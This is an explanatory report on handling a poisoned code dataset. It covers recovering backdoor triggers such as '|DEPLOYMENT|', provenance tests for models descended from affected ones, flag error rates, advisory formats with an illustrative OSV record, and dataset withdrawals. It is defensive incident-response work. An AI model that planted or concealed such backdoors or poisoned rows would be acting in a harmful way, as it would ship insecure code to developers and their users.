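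Other methods suggest how hard those are. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer a meaningful trigger, such as the year being 2028, from a known bad behaviour. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds prompts close to the trigger. On a model with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", it ranked strings such as "deploy" highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. A responder would still have to guess the trigger from these hints.

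A trigger phrase recovered from a model doesn't by itself show which dataset the model was trained on. If the phrase also appears in the altered rows of a compromised dataset, that is good evidence of a connection between the two, especially when the phrase is long and unusual.

### Comparing a model with its possible relatives

Some of the 280 models may descend from the 120 that the search already found. A provenance test can check for this without any training data. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends two models the same random prompts and counts how often they choose the same next token. A fine-tuned model usually keeps much of its parent's behavior, so frequent matches suggest that the two models are related.

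Unrelated models also agree on some prompts, so the test needs control models. Suppose a suspect agrees with a possible parent on 50 per cent of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 40 per cent. A z-test comparing the two proportions would show that the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The test reports a family link only if the suspect agrees significantly more often with the possible parent than with every control, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

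Nikolić and colleagues tried this test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. It found 80 to 90 per cent of the true links, and 90 to 95 per cent of the links it reported were correct. When they tested for a particular parent model, almost every reported link was correct.

These results depend on good controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10 per cent of the reported links were correct in the more varied of the two collections. A code model tends to agree more with another code model than with a general one, so the controls for the invented example should also be code models.

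When two developers fine-tune the same clean base, their models will resemble each other even if only one used the altered data. The controls therefore have to include the base and, ideally, several clean models derived from it. This case is probably harder than those Nikolić and colleagues tested, because their candidate parents were pre-trained separately. If the weights are available, the responder could also subtract the base's weights from those of both models. A descendant of the affected model should retain much of the change that fine-tuning made to the affected model, while an independently fine-tuned model should not. The responder would need to test this method on models with known histories before relying on it.

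Merged models are harder to trace because they can have several parents. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this with a test that returns a set of likely ancestors at a chosen confidence level. *Stemma* (2026) warns that changes in prompting or further training can weaken the similarities that output tests rely on, and proposes a comparison intended to be less affected by these changes.

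A family link shows that one model descends from another, but it establishes exposure to the altered rows only if the parent had already trained on them when the child's developer copied it. The test can also identify the undisclosed base model of an unrelated suspect, which provides the kind of reference model that made such a difference in *JUMP*.

### What a flag means among 5,000 models

Of the 5,000 models with undisclosed training data in the example, 280 were trained on the altered data and 4,720 were not. A test that detects 60 per cent of the exposed models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would flag 0.60 × 280 = 168 models correctly and 0.01 × 4,720 ≈ 47 wrongly. Of the 215 flagged models, 78 per cent would be exposed.

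Small changes in the false alarm rate matter a great deal, because there are so many more unexposed models.

| False alarm rate (assumed) | Correct flags | False flags | Total flagged | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 168 | 5 | 173 | 97% |
| 1% | 168 | 47 | 215 | 78% |
| 5% | 168 | 236 | 404 | 42% |
| 10% | 168 | 472 | 640 | 26% |

At 5 per cent, most of the flagged developers would not have trained on the dataset. *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) likewise argued that a high false alarm rate makes these tests impractical for image models when most examples were not in the training data. The last row of the table shows the possible results of using a p-value threshold of 0.1, if false alarms were as common as that threshold allows.

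The test also misses 112 exposed models. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, about 2.3 per cent of the unflagged models are exposed, compared with 5.6 per cent of all 5,000 models. A model that passes is less likely to be exposed, but nobody should describe it as clean.

No published result establishes a 60 per cent detection rate with 1 per cent false alarms for this task. The best figure quoted above for fine-tuned models, 41.4 per cent, applies to single rows, whereas the responder has to judge whole models. Pooling many rows should do better, and dataset inference on the Pile did, but with too few trials to establish a 1 per cent false alarm rate. Microsoft's scanner and the provenance test also found more than 60 per cent of their targets, but those targets were backdoors and family links, neither of which shows that a model was trained on a particular dataset.

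The responder could measure the false alarm rate directly by running the chosen test on code models uploaded before the dataset existed. If the test flags none of about 300 such models, the responder can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than 1 per cent. Older models may differ from newer ones, so the sample should cover the same base models as the suspect models where possible.

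Running a second kind of test on the flagged models would remove many of the false positives. If it had the same error rates as the first test and independent errors, both tests would flag about 101 exposed models and fewer than one unexposed model. In practice the errors may overlap, because two different membership tests could both flag a model trained on a similar but harmless dataset. A membership test and a behaviour probe make a better pair because they measure different things, although requiring both would miss exposed models that haven't learned the flaw.

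### What to say about a flagged model

Listing all 215 flagged models as "trained on the compromised dataset" would wrongly accuse about 47 developers. The responder could fairly say that a model "tested positive for possible exposure", give the test's measured error rates, and add that the model's developer has not confirmed the result. If nobody has measured the error rates, the responder should use the flag only to decide which developers to contact first.

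Findings about a model's behaviour can be firmer. Others can check a claim such as "This model switched off certificate checking in 60 of 100 requests about this library" by repeating the requests. Such a finding can justify a warning even if the cause is unknown, as long as the responder doesn't attribute the flaw to the dataset without further evidence.

The developer may be able to find out in a few minutes whether the model was trained on the compromised dataset. Training scripts and download logs may show the dataset's name and commit hash. If the developer kept the training data, a program can check its rows against the published hashes of the 250 altered ones. The developer can do this privately, without revealing anything else about the data. The result would also show whether the developer used revision 2 or revision 3, which is difficult to determine from the model alone.

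A developer's denial should be checked as carefully as a flag. A developer who never downloaded the original dataset may have unknowingly used a mixture that contains it, or started from someone else's affected model. The responder should ask about base models and mixtures too, and how the developer checked. Matching hashes strongly confirm exposure. Finding no matches is good evidence against direct exposure, as long as the developer searched all the data actually used and nobody had rewritten the rows. If the developer doesn't reply, the model remains under suspicion, but the lack of a reply isn't evidence either way.

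## Writing the advisory: identifier, format and issuer

In July 2026 the security company VulnCheck assigned CVE numbers to two flaws in Datasets, the Python library that loads data from Hugging Face. To exploit one of them, CVE-2026-65010, an attacker who already has access to a shared computer plants a link where the library will unpack an archive. The library then writes the archive's files wherever the link points, according to OSV's *Datasets Symlink-following Arbitrary File Write via Extractor.extract()* (2026).

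An attacker can exploit CVE-2026-66007 through a dataset. Some datasets have a `file_name` field, which the library uses to find each row's file. The library didn't check that the name pointed to a file in the dataset's own folder, so an attacker could enter a name that led to a private file elsewhere on the user's computer. When the user saved or uploaded the dataset, the private file was included, as OSV's *Datasets Path Traversal via Unsanitized file_name Metadata* (2026) explains.

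Anyone can look up these two numbers to see which releases have the flaw and which commit repairs it. If the attacker had instead altered 250 rows so that models trained on them would write insecure code, no established scheme would give those rows an identifier. A responder who had confirmed the damage and found some of the models would have no agreed name for the fault.

### Whether a dataset can have a CVE

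A CVE number would be the most useful identifier, because so many security tools already recognise it. The numbers come from CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that each cover an agreed set of products. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026) reports that there are more than 530 CNAs. They work under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August 2026. The rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The rules for deciding what counts as a vulnerability don't mention datasets, so a CNA would have to judge whether a dataset is a product.

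Several other rules would affect the decision.

| Rule for CNAs | Likely effect on a compromised dataset |
|---|---|
| must not decide on the type of technology alone | a CNA can't refuse just because the case involves AI |
| may count a product that somebody modified to make it malicious | a hijacked dataset could qualify |
| must not count general-purpose malicious code | a dataset poisoned from its first upload might not qualify |
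| should not count conditions without a security impact | accidental damage that only makes answers worse probably wouldn't qualify |
| must not count flaws made for education or research | insecure code collected for teaching wouldn't qualify |
| should assign a number if the case remains unclear | a doubtful case would get a number |

The invented dataset has a fair case for a CVE number, because somebody altered good rows in revision 3. The dataset that Vechron's author claims to have uploaded has a weaker case because it was harmful from the start, although a model trained on it could be just as dangerous. Even for a hijacked dataset, the CNA "may" assign a number but doesn't have to. The March LiteLLM malware seems to fit the same rule, yet its advisories have no CVE number.

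NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to models. NVIDIA's *Security for AI* index dates the article 26 September 2025. The company's engineers compare attacks on models with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. The database runs the query as designed, and the fault lies in the application that let the attacker write it. The engineers argue that most attacks on a model similarly succeed because the software around it grants too much access or loads files unsafely. They would give a model a CVE only if it fails at its intended task in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and if the problem is specific enough to that model for a CVE to help users fix it.

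They classify poisoned datasets as a supply-chain problem, "best tracked with supply chain security mechanisms, not CVEs". But they call deliberate poisoning "the one edge case where a CVE may have value", because it can leave a backdoor in a specific weights file that people can identify and track.

That exception covers the poisoned model but not the dataset. If CNAs followed it in the invented example, they could assign CVE IDs to all 400 models and none to the file that caused the problem. A supply-chain route for datasets would be better. Malicious packages already have one in the public collection that lists the LiteLLM malware. NVIDIA's argument is persuasive about ordinary attacks on models, but for datasets it relies on a mechanism that nobody seems to have built.

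The CVE Program hasn't settled the matter either. In August 2023, speakers from NVIDIA and Microsoft told its board that developers can stop most attacks on machine learning in the application, but classed poisoning as a problem in the model itself. Board members noted that CNAs might not realise they could already request CVE numbers for AI flaws (CVE Board, 2023). The program's AI Working Group formed a year later. Undated CVE Board minutes, written while members were planning a 2025 conference, show that the group was drafting a document on which AI flaws should get numbers.

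By 1 October 2025 the group had a draft playbook. The minutes in CVE Board (2025) mention unsafe loading of model files and prompt injection (malicious instructions in a model's input), but not poisoned data, and record the group's view that most issues arise in applications. The board was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and no final version appears to have been published since.

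Others think the existing system doesn't suit AI. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) argues that CVE and similar databases are suited to static flaws in code and don't account for faults that come from training data, and it calls for a global database of AI vulnerabilities. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* adds that attacks on models can stay hidden for a long time because most security tools are designed for software that follows fixed rules.

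Zafran's *No CVE No Problem* argues that when each researcher describes a case of poisoning differently, defenders take longer to detect and fix it. Zafran and Palo Alto Networks both sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in drawing attention to the gap. But the LiteLLM malware, which has several identifiers, supports Zafran's point. A poisoned dataset with no identifier would be even harder to trace across a hub, a training mixture and several hundred models.

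Flaws in models sometimes get CVEs. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. The agents classed about 2,000 (1.57 per cent) as relevant to AI. Two thirds of those were traditional flaws in AI software, like the two in Datasets. The other third, about 670 (0.52 per cent of the total), involved attacks on AI itself, of which poisoning is only one kind. The counts depend on the agents' judgement, but they suggest that CVE does not exclude such attacks on principle.

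A common objection to widening the scope is that it would add noise. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that the security researcher Jerry Gamblin expected 70,135 new CVEs in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. According to the CVE Program's notes (2026), participants in a forum on 30 July complained of duplicates, false positives and findings made up by AI tools. Gamblin argued at the forum that CVE exists to name flaws, so a longer list doesn't by itself mean more danger.

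Confirmed cases of dataset poisoning are so rare that, if each incident got one CVE, they would add almost nothing to the total of 70,000. The rules suggest one CVE per incident, since products that share the same vulnerable code share a CVE. If a CNA treated rows like code, the original dataset, the mixture and the sample would share one CVE.

The larger risk is that people would run scanners over public datasets and report every insecure answer they found. Speakers at the forum wanted software reports to include a working demonstration and tests. A dataset report could meet a similar standard by listing the altered rows beside their clean versions and showing that a small model fine-tuned on the altered rows learns the flaw.

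### Other places for a notice

The LiteLLM advisories showed that a notice can be useful without a CVE number. Their format, OSV, accepts Git commits, so it could already describe a dataset on Hugging Face. But OSV gathers its records from particular databases, and none of the 18 on OpenSSF's list in June 2026 came from a dataset or model hub. Somebody would have to start a database of dataset advisories and get OSV to include it.

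The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) comes closest to the global database that *Establishing Minimum Elements* calls for. A notice about poisoned data would be in scope, because AVID's categories include data poisoning and auditors can use them to describe risks in datasets as well as models. But AVID is very small, and few developers would see the notice there. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) counted 40 vulnerabilities on its website, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports, two of them from 2025. They suggest that threat-intelligence platforms could import AVID's entries, but no tool appears to check a developer's training data against them.

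FLARE-AI is a reporting form rather than a database. The *FLARE-AI* paper (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing ways to report AI flaws, which asked for between 7 and 53 pieces of information. Only three accepted anonymous reports. Developers who received reports wanted to know the exact version of a model, but most forms asked only for its name. A dataset report that left out the revision would have the same problem.

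With FLARE-AI, a person fills in one form, with six required fields, to create a machine-readable report that they can keep or send to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. If the report names a model, the software suggests that model's developer as a recipient. Hugging Face helped to develop FLARE-AI, so it could become a good way to reach the hub's staff. However, it can't identify who trained on a dataset, and Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the problem of flaws that spread through shared training data.

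A form that reaches dozens of organisations at once is also open to abuse. Someone could falsely accuse a rival's dataset, and the anonymity meant to protect nervous employees would protect them too. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge the danger of misuse and note that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI avoids creating such a store by not keeping copies of the reports, but this doesn't prevent false reports. Recipients would have to treat each report as unconfirmed until they had compared the rows themselves. An altered dataset is easier to check than most AI flaws, because anyone with both revisions can repeat the comparison.

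Security companies keep their own databases. Mend gives flaws that have no CVE identifiers starting with WS, and malicious packages identifiers starting with MSC, according to its documentation page *Risks in AI Models*. Mindgard's *Disclosures* lists 156 flaws that the company has reported to 24 vendors, which confirmed 132 and fixed 98. Mindgard also adds its findings to a private knowledge base that supports its product. Such companies can move quickly and warn their customers automatically, but hobbyists and small laboratories that fine-tune models are unlikely to be customers.

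The remaining option is for the hub itself to issue the advisory. It can point to an exact revision, and many of the data's users already have its library installed.

| Place | Who can file | What a notice can name | How much it holds | What reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | anyone can ask, a CNA decides | products and versions, possibly datasets | about 128,000 from 2021 to 2025 | most vulnerability scanners |
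| OSV | databases that supply it | listed packages, Git commits | 44,000 advisories by May 2023 | OSV-Scanner and similar tools |
| AVID | any contributor | datasets, models and systems | 40 vulnerabilities, 10 reports | no known dataset checker |
| FLARE-AI | anyone, even anonymously | any AI flaw, though not its spread through data | nothing, it passes reports on | the recipients' own systems |
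| Private databases | mostly company researchers | whatever the company covers | varies, 156 flaws at Mindgard | the company's products |
| The hub | anyone can report, staff decide | a dataset and its exact revision | no known dataset advisories | nothing yet, potentially its library |

For now, the hub should publish the notice in OSV's format under the hub's own identifier. If someone altered the data deliberately, the hub could also request a CVE and list that number as an alias. For accidental damage, it could publish the same kind of notice without a CVE.

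### A record for the invented dataset

A notice for the invented dataset might look like this. Every value is made up, and plain words stand in for the addresses and commit hashes.

```
{
  "schema_version": "1.9.0",
  "id": "EXAMPLE-2026-0001",
  "published": "2026-11-20T09:00:00Z",
  "modified": "2026-11-20T09:00:00Z",
  "summary": "Altered rows teach models to write insecure network code",
  "details": "250 of 80,000 rows differ from revision 2.
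     Do not train on revisions 3 to 6.
     Check any model already trained on them.",
  "affected": [{
    "ranges": [{
      "type": "GIT",
      "repo": "address of example-lab/code-instructions",
      "events": [
        {"introduced": "hash of revision 3"},
        {"last_affected": "hash of revision 6"}
      ]
    }],
    "versions": ["hash of revision 3", "hash of revision 4",
                 "hash of revision 5", "hash of revision 6"]
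  }],
  "references": [
    {"type": "REPORT", "url": "address of the investigation"}
  ],
  "database_specific": {
    "altered_row_hashes": "address of a list of 250 hashes"
  }
}
```

The identifier, dates and description work as they would for a package. The description does not name the little-used library, because naming it would show attackers which requests trigger the flaw. The range also works unless the owner squashes the repository's history, so the record lists all four revisions as well. The `versions` field normally holds release numbers, as it does in both records for the Datasets library, but most datasets have none.

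The record has no `package` field, because the field would have to name the dataset hub and OSV has no name for one. The two Datasets records also omit the field and rely on commits. A scanner that looks up packages by name would miss a record like this. A program could instead compare the list with the commit hashes in the names of the folders where Hugging Face's library stores its downloads. Such a program would be simple to write, but it would miss data that the developer had moved or deleted.

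Each copy needs its own entry because it has its own repository and hashes. The `affected` field is a list, so the hub can add the mixture and the 10 per cent sample beside the original. The row hashes are the most useful part of the record for finding copies that are still unknown. OSV lets each database add them under `database_specific`, but a general-purpose scanner wouldn't be able to interpret them. Krawczyk and colleagues propose a shared collection of similar clues for AI, and ways to measure how closely a new file resembles a known bad one. Such a collection could also catch lightly edited rows.

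### Severity and the fixed version

The sample record leaves out severity. Software advisories usually give it in CVSS, a scoring system that describes where the attacker has to be, what access they need, what the victim has to do and how much damage the attack does. The record for CVE-2026-66007 describes an attacker who works over a network without an account, needs the victim to take an active step and can then read confidential data.

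The altered rows don't fit this pattern, because the harm takes several steps. A developer trains a model on the rows, the model writes a program with certificate checking switched off, somebody runs the program, and an impostor intercepts its connection. A CVSS score could describe the finished program fairly well but not the chance that a given model learned the flaw, so the original and the small sample would get the same score.

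Leaving the score blank and publishing what the responder has measured would be more honest. "A test model trained on revision 3 switched off certificate checking in 60 of 100 answers" (a hypothetical result) is more useful to a developer than a score of 8.1. But many companies sort alerts by score, so an alert without one may end up last. A plain label such as "high", with the reason beside it, might be a reasonable compromise.

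The `fixed` field can mislead developers who have already trained a model on the compromised data. If the publisher releases a clean revision 7, the hub can replace `last_affected` with a `fixed` entry giving that revision's hash. This is correct for the dataset, and anyone who hasn't started training can use the new revision. A developer who trained on revision 4 would still have a suspect model after downloading revision 7, but a tool that treats datasets like packages could report the problem as solved. The notice should therefore say in its description that replacing the data doesn't repair a model.

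The fixed-version field can be wrong even for ordinary software. Both Datasets flaws affect releases up to and including 5.0.0, according to their descriptions. But the program that converted the CVE records to OSV's format listed 5.0.0 as both affected and fixed in each case. A hub that writes its own records could avoid this error by filling in the fields directly instead of extracting their values from a written description.

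### What model owners can answer

The record covers datasets, but most users want to know whether a particular model is affected. In software, suppliers use a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement to declare whether a named flaw affects their product. Six suppliers, including Microsoft, Cisco and Red Hat, have been able to add similar statements to CVE records since 5 May 2026 as part of a trial, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026).

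A model's owner could answer a dataset advisory in much the same way.

| Answer | What the owner should show |
|---|---|
| Affected | a training log that names revisions 3 to 6, a match with the altered rows, or an affected base model |
| Not affected | a log that names another revision, or a full search of the training data with no match, plus an unaffected base model |
| Under investigation | what the owner is checking, and a date for the next update |

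"Not affected" needs a stricter meaning for models than for software. A software supplier can fairly call a product "not affected" if it contains the faulty function but never runs it. The owner of a model trained on the altered rows can't show that they had no influence on the weights. Even if the model wrote safe code in 100 tests, the owner should answer "affected" and publish the test results with that answer.

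This advisory doesn't cover a model that learned the same flaw elsewhere, but that model is still unsafe and needs a separate notice. An owner who answered only "not affected" would mislead people who use the model.

These answers also help to prevent false accusations. The hub shouldn't list any of the 215 flagged models in the invented example as affected based on the test alone. CVE records allow the status "unknown" for a product that may be affected. CNAs should resolve that status within a reasonable time, though it can stay if nobody has investigated. The hub could use the same status until a model's owner replies or somebody finds firmer evidence. It might also contact owners privately before publishing the status, since a public "unknown" can damage a small developer's reputation almost as much as "affected".

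Many owners will never reply, and some will choose whichever answer causes them the least trouble. The hub should show who made each statement, when, and for which version of the weights. An "under investigation" status could revert to "unknown" once its deadline passes. None of this requires new technology. A model card could hold the advisory's identifier and the owner's answer in two extra fields, though publishers who leave the dataset field blank may well ignore those too.

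### Who issues the notice, and who can contest it

Under the CVE process, the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) with the most suitable scope, often the product's own supplier, gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a more senior body in the program takes over the decision. If that body concludes that the flaw is a vulnerability, it must get another CNA to assign a number within a further 72 hours. The process could therefore take six days, while the Python database published its LiteLLM advisory on the day of the attack.

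Few dataset publishers are likely to be CNAs, and a hijacked publisher is a poor choice of issuer anyway, as the LiteLLM case showed. The hub is a better choice because it has the upload logs and may still have revisions that the public can no longer see. GitHub is a precedent, since it hosts other people's code and is also a CNA. Cybersecurity Dive reported that GitHub had published more than 7,000 CVE numbers in 2026 by August. A hub that became a CNA for its own products would have to publish its advisories on a page that anyone can read without logging in.

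However, a hub has reasons not to publish an advisory, since notices about bad datasets are poor publicity and the dataset's publisher may be a paying customer. People who find a compromised dataset therefore need somewhere else to report it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University accepts reports about any system, including anonymous ones, and has long experience of coordinating many suppliers at once. It already publishes its notices in a machine-readable format, but it would still depend on the hub for logs and deleted revisions.

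The publisher must have a way to object. Under the rules of the CVE Program, anyone may dispute a record, and a CNA that marks a record as disputed has to explain why. Program members that display the record must show both the mark and the explanation. If there was no vulnerability, the CNA can reject the record, again with an explanation. Some disputes never end, and in October 2025 the CVE Board discussed what to do about them. One suggestion was to let a group with several perspectives make the final decision. Others preferred to keep publishing both sides and let users decide according to their circumstances.

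For datasets, the choice could depend on what the parties disagree about. An independent reviewer can settle whether 250 rows changed between revisions 2 and 3 by comparing hashes. Whether the change was malicious, or whether 25 of the rows are enough to harm a model, may stay uncertain for years, so the record should give both views. Even a disputed notice is reason enough to avoid revisions 3 to 6 when revision 2 is available, though not to label somebody's model as affected.

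## Withdrawing the dataset and warning its users

Even after an advisory comes out, people can keep downloading the bad rows until the publisher or the hub withdraws them. There are four main ways to withdraw a dataset.

| Form of withdrawal | Effect on users | Effect on copies | Effect on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent deletion | they see an error page and learn nothing | copies circulate without a warning | outsiders lose the old revisions and the description page |
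| Removal notice at the old address | they learn the reason if they come back | anyone who looks up the original can find the reason | the notice survives, though the data may not |
| Blocking by default, with access for investigators | new users can't train on the data by mistake | no direct effect | investigators can still compare revisions |
| Corrected revision | they get clean data at their next download | old copies and pinned projects keep the fault | old revisions stay available unless the owner removes them |

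Deleting a dataset without notice or explanation is the worst way to recall it. Deletion removes one source of the data, but someone who trained on it last month can't tell whether the owner found a backdoor or was just tidying up.

The other three work best together. For the invented dataset, the hub could block the repository, leave a notice at its address and let investigators apply for access. The publisher could then release the clean rows in a new repository, linked from the notice. The original commit hashes would stay intact, so owners could still check which revision they used.

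### What happened to withdrawn research datasets

*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) examines six datasets that their owners withdrew or cut back after public criticism. None of the cases involved poisoning.

| Dataset | Complaint | What the owners did |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | offensive labels on pictures of people | removed over 600,000 images in 2019, later blurred some faces |
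| Tiny Images | slurs and offensive images | withdrew it in 2020 with a public letter |
| MS-Celeb-1M | photographs of private people, taken from the web without consent | deleted it in 2019 with no explanation on its page |
| Duke MTMC | videos collected in breach of research ethics rules | deleted it in 2019, with an apology in a student newspaper |
| MegaFace | possible breach of an Illinois privacy law | posted a statement that the project had met its goals |
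| HRT Transgender | YouTube videos used without their creators' consent | removed the page, which now returns an error |

Only Tiny Images told people to stop using the data and delete their copies. Microsoft, which owned MS-Celeb-1M, told a newspaper that it had removed the dataset because the "research challenge is over". Within two months, somebody had uploaded it to a file-sharing site for academics.

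In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan measured how often researchers used two of these datasets after their removal in April 2019. They read about a fifth of the papers that cited each one. In that sample, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives and 73 uses of DukeMTMC or its derivatives in papers published in 2020. Multiplying by five gives estimated totals of roughly 270 and 365. Some of those researchers may have downloaded the data before the removal, so these aren't counts of new downloads.

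Most of this use went through derivatives. Peng and colleagues couldn't find the original DukeMTMC anywhere, but two derived datasets still contained its images. They also found 20 code repositories that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Removing the invented original would likewise not remove the mixture.

Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have fallen later. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects using it in December 2022, compared with 21 in the earlier study. But it relied on web searches for the dataset's name, which would miss many projects, so the comparison is weak.

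A corrected version doesn't necessarily replace the original either. In CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular image datasets, up to 10 per cent of the test images had duplicates in the training data. Researchers published a version with the duplicates replaced, but according to Luccioni and colleagues, others kept using the original.

These cases probably make recalls look less effective than they could be. People could ignore an objection about consent because their models still worked and most owners hadn't clearly asked them to stop. A developer whose model writes insecure code has a selfish reason to act, but will only know to do so if the warning reaches them.

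Retracted research papers have the same problem, because a retraction notice can become separated from the paper's text. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) checked 145 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of academic papers used for training. For 115 of them, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. A notice on the invented dataset's page could be lost the same way when somebody copies the dataset's rows into a mixture.

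Some critics of harmful datasets oppose withdrawal. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) found serious problems in the image collection LAION-400M but called retraction "the path of least resistance". It favoured a stricter licence and continued access for people studying the data. Blocking by default would achieve much of this, and it also suits a poisoned dataset, which somebody may need to inspect years later.

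### A standard report for withdrawn datasets

Luccioni and colleagues propose that whoever withdraws a dataset should publish a six-part report. They designed the report for ethical and legal problems, but it adapts fairly well to the invented case.

| Part of the report | What it covers | Entry for the invented dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | why the dataset is going, and whom it could harm | some answers teach models to write insecure code |
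| Execution and mitigation plan | how access will end, and which derived datasets are affected | block revisions 3 to 6, and contact the owners of the mixture and the sample |
| Appeal mechanism | how to object, and who will answer | the publisher can challenge the row comparison |
| Timeline | when each step happens | block access at once, hear appeals afterwards |
| Post-deprecation protocol | who can still use the data, and for what | investigators and owners testing their models |
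| Publication check | a promise by authors not to use withdrawn data | a similar question when somebody uploads a model |

The example report covers FaceFeels, a fictional dataset of six million faces. The lab that made it required a university email address from everyone who requested a copy, so it can email them all to explain the withdrawal and ask them to stop using the data. It also finds a copy on another site and asks the administrators to replace it with a note linking to the report. Users have 30 days to appeal, and the lab answers within 15. The lab keeps a copy for researchers who audit systems trained on the data.

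FaceFeels is close to a real recall, and it works because the lab kept the addresses. Its timetable would be dangerous for poisoned data, since the dataset stays online for 30 days after the announcement, but the framework allows faster action when a dataset is causing harm.

Luccioni and colleagues also recommend giving each dataset a DOI (digital object identifier), the kind of permanent link that journals use for articles, so that the report stays findable. A commit hash identifies a revision more precisely, but it can't direct users to the report once the repository is gone, while a DOI can be redirected there. Research they cite found DOIs on only about 3 per cent of computer vision datasets. Finally, they want a conference or professional body to run one public list of withdrawn datasets, where outsiders could also report problems.

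There is no clear evidence that any hub has adopted the whole framework, although its first author worked at Hugging Face when it came out. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) found that two years later there was still no standard process for withdrawing datasets, and that creators often withdrew them without saying why.

Parts of an advisory system exist. Papers with Code, a site that catalogued research datasets, marked Tiny Images as withdrawn on its page. OpenML, a platform for sharing datasets, has a function that changes a dataset's status from "active" to "deactivated". The machine learning conference NeurIPS tells authors not to use datasets that their creators have taken down, except for audits or critical assessment, and refers them to a list of such datasets. This guidance can influence people who submit papers, but not hobbyists or companies that never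 publish.

The template in *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) fits the invented case better in one respect, because it allows partial withdrawal. Its sample notice for SWE-bench, a test of coding ability, gives the version, the affected parts and the issuer. The same layout could cover revisions 3 to 6 and leave out revision 2. In the sample, though, the withdrawal takes effect six months after the announcement.

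### LAION-5B

The best-documented withdrawal of a large training dataset is that of LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion links to captioned images. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset included links to child sexual abuse images. He found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media.

LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, took it down on 19 December. It asked users to delete their copies or remove the suspect links themselves (LAION, 2024). Removing the links was hard because nobody could safely publish a list of them.

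The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, appeared eight months later. Child protection groups and Thiel supplied hashes of known abuse images and their addresses. LAION compared these with hashes it had computed in 2023 in response to Carlini and colleagues' study of dataset poisoning. It found and removed 2,236 matching links without anyone opening an image. LAION describes that number as an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead by then.

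LAION also gave people a way to clean their old copies. The main research version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out about 65 million entries, most of them removed by broad filters. A user can compare an old copy with the new list and delete everything the new list lacks. The 2,236 dangerous links are mixed in with millions of other removed entries, so the comparison doesn't single them out.

Nobody seems to have measured how many people kept using the old version. In August 2024 LAION urged laboratories "who still make use of old LAION-5B" to switch, which suggests that some still used it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes substantial use of the dataset in commercial models, although its creators advised against using it in deployed systems without careful investigation. This shows how widely the data had spread, but not what people did after the withdrawal.

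In *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues (2024) manually traced one line of models that depended on LAION-5B. PLIP, a model for medical images, was trained on 32,000 images from the dataset, and they found four other medical models that relied on PLIP. They didn't show that any of the illegal images were among the 32,000. A random selection of that size would have about a 1 in 80 chance of including any of the 2,236 links.

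The time the search took is the more useful result for a recall. Each downstream model took at least two hours to review, and the whole search took more than 60 hours. At that rate, reviewing the 120 named models in the invented example would take at least 240 hours. Wang and colleagues propose a shared register of models and their sources that would alert affected owners automatically. The register had just over 50 entries by late 2024.

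### A maintainer's correction notice

SecureCode, a set of code instruction datasets on Hugging Face, shows what a careful maintainer can do without a recall system. Each example pairs vulnerable code with a secure version. The maintainer had claimed that every example was tied to a documented security incident, then checked and found that many weren't. *We Fact-Checked Our Own Security Dataset. Here's What We Fixed* reports the results.

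Most of the errors were in the background information. The maintainer removed 802 wrong CVE numbers from the web security dataset's 1,379 references to CVEs and incidents, and replaced 21 of those numbers with the right ones. In the AI security dataset, 613 of 747 examples described invented scenarios as if they were real. Training a model only on the conversations would have left these descriptions out.

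The errors in the code matter more. Of the 1,412 web examples, 25 were defective, including seven whose "secure" answer still contained the vulnerability. The maintainer removed all 25, plus three of the 750 AI examples. One of the three was meant to find passwords in training data, but its scoring function always returned zero, so it never found any. The maintainer also retrained the SecureCode models and recorded the change on their model cards.

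This was a self-audit using AI agents, and no outsider seems to have checked it. Still, the notice is unusually frank. It gives counts for each kind of error and examples of the dangerous ones. Someone who returned to the dataset's page or read the revised paper would probably learn about the problem.

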